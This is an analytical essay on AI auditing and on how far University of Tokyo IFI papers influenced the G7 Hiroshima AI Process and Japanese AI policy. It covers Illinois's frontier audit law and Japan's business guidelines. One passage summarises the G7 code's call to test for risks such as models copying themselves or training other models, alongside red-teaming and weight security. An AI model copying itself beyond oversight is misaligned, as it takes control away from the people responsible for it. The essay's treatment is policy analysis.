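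The most useful distinction in the audit paper is between auditing a system and auditing an organisation's internal controls. An auditor examines the trained model, its data and the software and hardware around it in the first case, and whether the organisation has suitable rules and its staff follow them in the second.

The vendor in the chatbot example could pass an audit of its controls if it tested every release and a manager approved the results, even if no test included a question about deadlines. An auditor who asked the chatbot several hundred questions about benefits would be much more likely to find the error, but that finding would be out of date if the vendor updated the chatbot a week later. An audit can cover the company's controls, the chatbot's answers, or both, so people who hear that a company has passed an AI audit may wrongly assume that the auditor tested the AI's answers.

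Ema and colleagues identify five obstacles to AI audits, and apply them to a hypothetical service that makes hiring decisions from job applications and recorded interviews:

- The technology is complex. The service has no single correct output for an auditor to compare with, and it may judge the same applicant differently after further training.
- Institutions are undeveloped. In September 2023 there were no general standards for AI auditors or their procedures, so auditors had to design their own.
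- Performance is hard to define. Treating similar individuals alike can conflict with equal results for men and women, and employers have wide discretion over whom they hire.
- The boundaries are unclear. An audit might have to include subcontractors, outside software libraries, recruitment agencies that supply data and the staff who labelled past employees as good or bad.
- Supply and demand do not match. Few people have the skills, auditors fear liability greater than their fees, and companies have little reason to pay for an audit.

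The hiring case also has a problem that better auditors could not easily solve. If an employer hires 10 of 100 applicants, it can later see how those 10 perform, but it never learns how the other 90 would have done. A service that wrongly rejects good candidates can therefore look very accurate. An auditor can compare rejection rates between groups, but someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. In practice, the group expects auditors to confirm that a service stays within limits they and the managers set beforehand, while the public may expect a promise that the service is free of bias.

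### Three recommendations and an appendix

Ema and colleagues recommend designing a system for AI audits, training auditors, and updating audit methods as the technology changes. The system should balance quality against cost, since cheap audits may be worthless and expensive ones may keep companies from using AI at all. It should also allow audits before release and specify who pays when an audit covers several organisations. They want standards that work across borders, because a country that requires audits could otherwise create a trade barrier. They also propose new qualifications for individual auditors and the organisations they work in.

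All this is sensible, but it mostly addresses the supply of audits. The group says companies lack incentives to undergo audits, but it doesn't say which systems should need one or choose between compulsion and other incentives, such as cheaper insurance for audited companies. It suggests considering liability exemptions or insurance to protect auditors. That might bring more auditors into the market, but they would have less reason to be careful if being wrong carried no risk for them.

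The main text concerns AI that recognises and predicts things, and an appendix explains what generative AI adds. Auditors may have to examine copyright, false information, emotional manipulation and people's dependence on AI. They may need records of users' prompts and may have to test the filters that block or alter inappropriate ones. They may also have to check the interface, for example whether it warns people not to enter confidential information.

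Many generative services also rely on a large model that another company built. The chatbot vendor could give an auditor its logs and filters, but probably not the developer's model or training data. Auditing every chatbot built on that model would repeat much of the work and still not examine the model itself. This is a good reason to audit the developer directly and let companies that build on its model use the results, though the group does not propose this.

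### Audit requirements since 2023

Ema and colleagues found no binding rule in Japan that required AI audits as of September 2023. Financial law might require an auditor to examine an AI system that helped prepare a company's accounts, but only as part of auditing those accounts.

Japan's AI Act of 2025 changed little in this respect. It has no penalties, and only one of its 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* reports that the government study group whose findings shaped the Act favoured promoting safety assessments and certification. In the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government acknowledges concerns that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves, blur responsibility, and it plans to develop platforms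 for evaluating AI's performance and trustworthiness.

Liability law may supply some of the missing incentive. METI says a business may be able to show it took reasonable care partly by checking whether its supplier holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This gives customers a reason to ask for a certificate and suppliers a reason to get one, though the certificate does not decide the case. It mainly concerns how an organisation manages AI, so a certified company can still sell a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline.

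Illinois has gone further with a law, signed by its governor in July 2026, that makes it the first American state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

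These rules answer several questions that Ema and colleagues left open: who needs an audit, how often, who pays and what the public gets to see. They also put the duty on the developer of the shared model. But the audit examines the developer's internal controls more than the system itself. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework, which the developer writes itself. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the purpose as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". A developer with modest standards might therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious standards.

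The framework mainly covers catastrophic risks, which the law limits to the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must separately report some smaller incidents, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These audits don't help a resident who loses a benefit or an applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects, and the law creates no right for private individuals to sue.

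## What influence did the recommendations have?

The September paper probably changed little in the G7's texts on AI, because the G7's ministers had settled most of the content a week before the paper came out. The people who worked on the papers had more influence, mainly in Japan, where several of them advised the government directly. They would probably have given much the same advice even if IFI had published nothing.

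### Few citations

Searches for the papers' titles have found no Japanese ministry, OECD or G7 document that cites them. Such searches can miss a footnote or a committee handout, and they don't reliably find academic citations. The few outside mentions of the September paper come from organisations connected to it. The law firm Atsumi & Sakai announced on the day of its release that one of the firm's partners had contributed feedback. A talk at Microsoft's AI Forum 2023 had the same title as the paper and referred the audience to it for details, and the paper's feedback list included someone from Microsoft's Japanese arm.

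The lack of citations is only weak evidence against influence, since governments often don't credit outside advice. In *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, written for the economy ministry, 飯野 (2024) charted the origins of Japan's AI guidelines for business. The chart includes work by the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and the White House, but nothing from IFI. However, it contains only official documents, so it would have left out work by any university.

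In a statement of 7 September 2023, the G7 digital ministers named one source for their list of priority risks, a report that the OECD had drafted in July and August (G7, 2023). The head of the OECD's AI unit had commented on IFI's March paper, so an idea from IFI could have reached the G7 through the OECD. But IFI also drew heavily on the OECD's work, which makes it hard to tell who influenced whom.

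### Advisers to the government

Four of the AI Strategy Council's eight members in May 2023 are on the September paper's feedback list: Matsuo (the council's chair), Ema, the lawyer Atsushi Okada and the engineer Yoshihiro Kawahara. Only Matsuo and Ema had been on the March list. Okada and Kawahara first appear on an IFI list after joining the council, so IFI may have approached them because they were advising the government. The overlap gave IFI access to policymakers, but it also meant that the government's thinking could influence IFI's paper.

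There are signs that the recommendations had some influence. On 26 May, the AI Strategy Council's members published the *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, which covered the issues that generative AI raised. They asked developers, providers and users to assess risks themselves. They wanted the government to rely on existing laws and guidelines where those were adequate, and to consider a further response where they might not be. They also called for more disclosure by developers, interoperability between countries, and consideration of certification and auditing.

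Much of the September paper had already appeared in the council's summary nearly four months earlier. The summary's full Japanese text contains the phrase "Responsible Deployment", which the members describe as a concept that was spreading internationally. IFI used the same Japanese phrase in the title of its September paper. Ema may have brought some of these ideas to the council, but the members wrote the summary together after intensive discussions with officials and did not record who contributed what.

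The council was more specific than IFI about dangerous misuse. Its members warned that people could obtain instructions for making weapons from generative AI, and that AI might plan cyberattacks or impersonate people to carry them out. The September paper included none of this detail, although Ema and three of her colleagues on the council contributed to both documents.

IFI had even closer ties to the economy ministry's expert group on AI guidelines for business. Toshiya Watanabe, IFI's deputy director, chaired it in 2023. Of the 18 people on the ministry's membership list, six are also on the September paper's feedback list and two more are on the March paper's. A working group of 11 people, mostly lawyers, included four from the September list. The main group also had two consumer representatives, while IFI's lists had none.

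The papers did not necessarily lead to these appointments. Watanabe had chaired the ministry's group on putting AI principles into practice in 2021, two years before IFI wrote to the G7. He still chaired the business guidelines group in March 2026, by then a vice-president of the Institute of Science Tokyo, according to IPA's *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン 検討会 委員名簿* (2026). Ema was no longer on the list. The ministry seems to have wanted experts with long experience in AI policy, and IFI's papers were one product of that experience.

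Two of the experts have since commented on the policies they helped to shape. Tagui Ichikawa, who sat on the ministry's main group, wrote a chronology of Japanese AI policy for CSIS, and Habuka, who sat on the working group, has analysed the G7's code of conduct. Both gave feedback on the March and September papers. They are well placed to explain what happened, but are not independent judges of how much the IFI network achieved.

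The UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, in October 2023, was another opportunity to reach policymakers. Participants in a session on generative AI heard about the Hiroshima AI Process and argued for open and inclusive discussion, according to Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI*. Ema's part in the session is unconfirmed.

### The March paper and the April declaration

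The closest match in wording is between the March paper and the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) of 30 April. The Institute for Future Initiatives had asked the G7 to respect the "institutional, social, and cultural context of the application", including the field and region. The ministers recognised that AI policies should be "adapted to the context of application". They also mentioned institutional characteristics, societal and cultural implications, and geographic and sectoral aspects, which cover all five of the institute's considerations.

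This is the best evidence that an IFI proposal reached a G7 text. The timing also fits, because IFI held its roundtable on the draft on 6 March, and government officials were among its research partners. But officials may have drafted the sentence before the roundtable, or they and IFI may both have borrowed from an earlier document.

The other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. In an action plan attached to the declaration, the G7 (2023) ministers planned a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes, and wanted to discuss support for start-ups. IFI had raised all these subjects in March. It had also asked the G7 to support the OECD's work and the development of international standards, and the ministers did both. But the OECD and the standards bodies were already doing this work, so the G7 had little need for IFI to suggest supporting it.

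The G7 ministers did not take up IFI's proposals for an accident-investigation system or for research on how people and AI should divide work. So the G7 agreed with IFI mainly on measures that governments already favoured.

The G7 clearly had some influence on the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) on interoperability. The March paper had called for interoperable management frameworks, but in September IFI took its account of interoperability between governance frameworks from the ministers' action plan.

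IFI's recommendations also competed with others. A CSIS group advised the 2023 G7 summit to establish a common vocabulary for AI and streamline regulation, according to idw, a German science news service. The head of CSIS's AI council was among those who commented on IFI's March paper, so the two groups' advice wasn't wholly separate. Sakamura's *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, from Toyo University, began with the same account of Japan's 2016 proposal that IFI gave. Japan's ruling party published its own AI white paper in April 2023 and had much more direct access to ministers than any university.

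### What the G7 had settled before the September paper

By 7 September, the G7 ministers had listed ten possible principles for developers of advanced AI. They include safety measures before release, public reports on what a model can and cannot do, security controls, watermarks and international standards. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, which the leaders welcomed on 30 October, has eleven principles, ten of which closely follow the ministers' list.

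The ministers had also decided on the parts of the final package: an OECD report, principles for everyone involved in AI, a code of conduct for developers, and joint projects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe essentially the same four parts in the framework that ministers endorsed in December. In their October statement, the G7 leaders said they were building on the progress made on 7 September (G7, 2023).

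The September list was more likely modelled on the White House commitments from July 2023 than on IFI's draft. It contains several things that IFI did not propose, including watermarks and safeguards against insider threats, which the White House commitments also cover, and it lacks the proposals most particular to IFI. The draft could still have influenced the list, because IFI sent it to experts in government before publishing it and discussed the comments on 3 August.

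The table compares some of IFI's proposals with the G7's later texts.

| IFI proposal | G7 texts, October to December 2023 | Was the G7 already working on it? |
|---|---|---|
| International standards | Tenth principle | Yes, in April |
| Different duties for developers, providers and users | Principles for all AI actors | Ministers promised principles for all actors on 7 September |
| Better AI literacy | Twelfth principle, for all AI actors | Ministers had discussed digital skills in April, but not AI literacy specifically |
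| Protection of copyright and personal data | Eleventh principle | Ministers were still considering it on 7 September |
| Sharing information about accidents | Incident reporting, in the second and fourth principles | Only more general information sharing |
| Public accident committees, insurance and victim support funds | Absent | No |
| Monitoring of market power and unfair contracts | Absent | Ministers had discussed market power in digital markets in April, but not unfair contracts |

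If IFI influenced the G7 after 7 September, it was most plausibly on incident reporting, because the G7 added it and IFI had recommended sharing information about accidents since March. But the idea was already common, and IFI itself had pointed to an existing public database of AI incidents.

The public had little chance to change the principles at the end. Japan opened a consultation on a draft on 24 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on international draft guiding principles*. The leaders welcomed the finished version six days later.

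The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* came later and are closer to the September paper in spirit. In them, the G7 recognises that people have different responsibilities at different stages of an AI system's life. It also adds a twelfth principle, on responsible use, under which everyone involved should try to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's. However, the G7 does not specify developers' responsibilities to providers or providers' responsibilities to users. The main purpose of IFI's stakeholder model was to set these out.

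### Where the G7 went further, and where it stopped

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers dangerous capabilities in far more detail than IFI's papers do. In it, the G7 asks developers to test whether their systems could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. Developers should also consider the risks of models copying themselves or training other models, and of a chain reaction that harms a whole city or community.

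The G7's methods are also more specific. It recommends red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, and outside testing at several points before and after release. It also recommends that developers restrict access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Neither the March paper nor the September paper recommends any of this. Matsuo, speaking to the Government of Japan, called it "a great achievement" that the code had a certain level of specificity, but that specificity did not come from the paper he had commented on.

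IFI went further than the G7 on what should happen after an accident. The code covers fixing problems and reporting incidents, but not a victim support fund, insurance or a public body to investigate. It also lacks IFI's proposals to protect jobs and to stop large companies dictating terms to small ones. One likely reason is that the code is voluntary guidance for developers, whereas these proposals mostly require governments to spend money or create institutions. The G7 could have added them to the wider framework, but each member would then have had to fund them.

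### Japan's guidelines for business

IFI hoped that the September paper would also help with domestic policy, and Japan's main guidance on AI came seven months later. On 19 April 2024, the economy ministry (METI) and the communications ministry (MIC) published the AI Guidelines for Business, which merged guidelines from 2017, 2019 and 2022, according to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). MIC had written the first two and METI the third. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024) also cites the AI Strategy Council's May 2023 summary as a basis, along with discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process.

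The categories of actor are a good test of IFI's influence, because IFI carefully defined eight of its own, including trainers and data providers. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2024) has three: AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. Under those guidelines, neither the publisher whose archive the start-up used in the invented chatbot case nor the resident who relied on the answer would have a separate category.

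The ministries' categories are much closer to those in the council's summary, which had already distinguished developers, providers and users. IFI had adapted its scheme from the communications ministry's 2019 guidelines, one of the three documents that the ministries merged, so the two schemes are similar partly because they share a source. Most of what IFI added to the 2019 scheme is missing from the ministries' version.

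Most of the guidelines' principles also predate IFI's recommendations. The communications ministry's 2026 white paper lists ten, including transparency, accountability, literacy and fair competition, all of which IFI also supported. All except safety were already in the government's 2019 social principles, which counted fairness, accountability and transparency as one principle.

Officials had already brought an outline of the new guidelines to the AI Strategy Council on 8 September 2023, a week before IFI published its paper (AI Strategy Council, *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). Ema, Matsuo, Okada and Kawahara attended that meeting and another on 7 November, when the council discussed how to ensure that companies followed the guidelines (AI Strategy Council, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). They could have argued for IFI's ideas at either meeting, but if they did, the results are hard to find in the guidelines'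 main categories and principles.

The ministries have kept revising the guidelines, as IFI had recommended for any new rules on AI. Version 1.1 followed in March 2025, and MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) is dated 31 March 2026. In 2024 the ministries were already planning regular revisions, and the G7 calls its own code a living document, so again the agreement with IFI's advice is not specific evidence of IFI's influence.

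### The AI Promotion Act

Although the Act of 2025 is a new law, it fits well with IFI's advice to rely on existing rules where possible, because it requires little of companies. It mainly organises the government's own work, through a headquarters led by the prime minister and a basic plan for AI. The government drew up its first plan within months of the Act taking full effect in September 2025.

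This is poor evidence of IFI's influence, however, because the AI Strategy Council had warned against excessive regulation in May 2023 and Japan had preferred guidelines for years before that. A law that adopted IFI's less familiar proposals, such as victim support funds or a public committee to investigate AI accidents, would have been much better evidence.

### Putting the G7 code into practice

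When the G7 leaders welcomed the code in 2023, it had no system for checking whether companies followed it. The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools, and the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025, according to CAIDP. Participating organisations publish reports on how they manage the risks of advanced AI. By December 2025, 24 organisations in eight countries had done so, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Institute for Future Initiatives. Japan had the most participants.

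Twenty-four participants is few for an international framework, although they include several of the most important developers. Japan's lead is consistent with IFI's claim that Japanese companies take unenforceable guidelines seriously. But the companies describe their own practices and can report tests that nobody else has repeated, so the reports are no substitute for the outside audits that IFI's study group had discussed.

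Japan has also tried to spread the Hiroshima AI Process beyond the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Friends Group for countries that support the process, and a Partners' Community for other organisations followed in February 2025. Their plan for 2026 consists of voluntary actions, including workshops on the reporting framework and a study of how it fits with different countries' rules, according to MIC's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (2026). Singapore's media and technology regulator is taking part in the study, which is the sort of comparison IFI wanted in September 2023. However, the G7 had already praised the OECD for similar work that April.

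Ema's clearest contribution to the process came at this later stage. Her group at the University of Tokyo led the writing of a handbook for organisations preparing transparency reports. It covers tasks such as gathering information within a company and getting departments to agree on what to publish. The group used the handbook to train companies at an event in Tokyo in November 2025, which IFI co-hosted with support from the Cabinet Office, the communications ministry and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Companies can use the handbook more directly than anything in the 2023 papers, although it helps them carry out a policy that the G7 had already chosen.

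Ema has also continued to advise the G7. The 2026 recommendations she wrote with Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues focus more on who can build and use AI than on how companies should control it.
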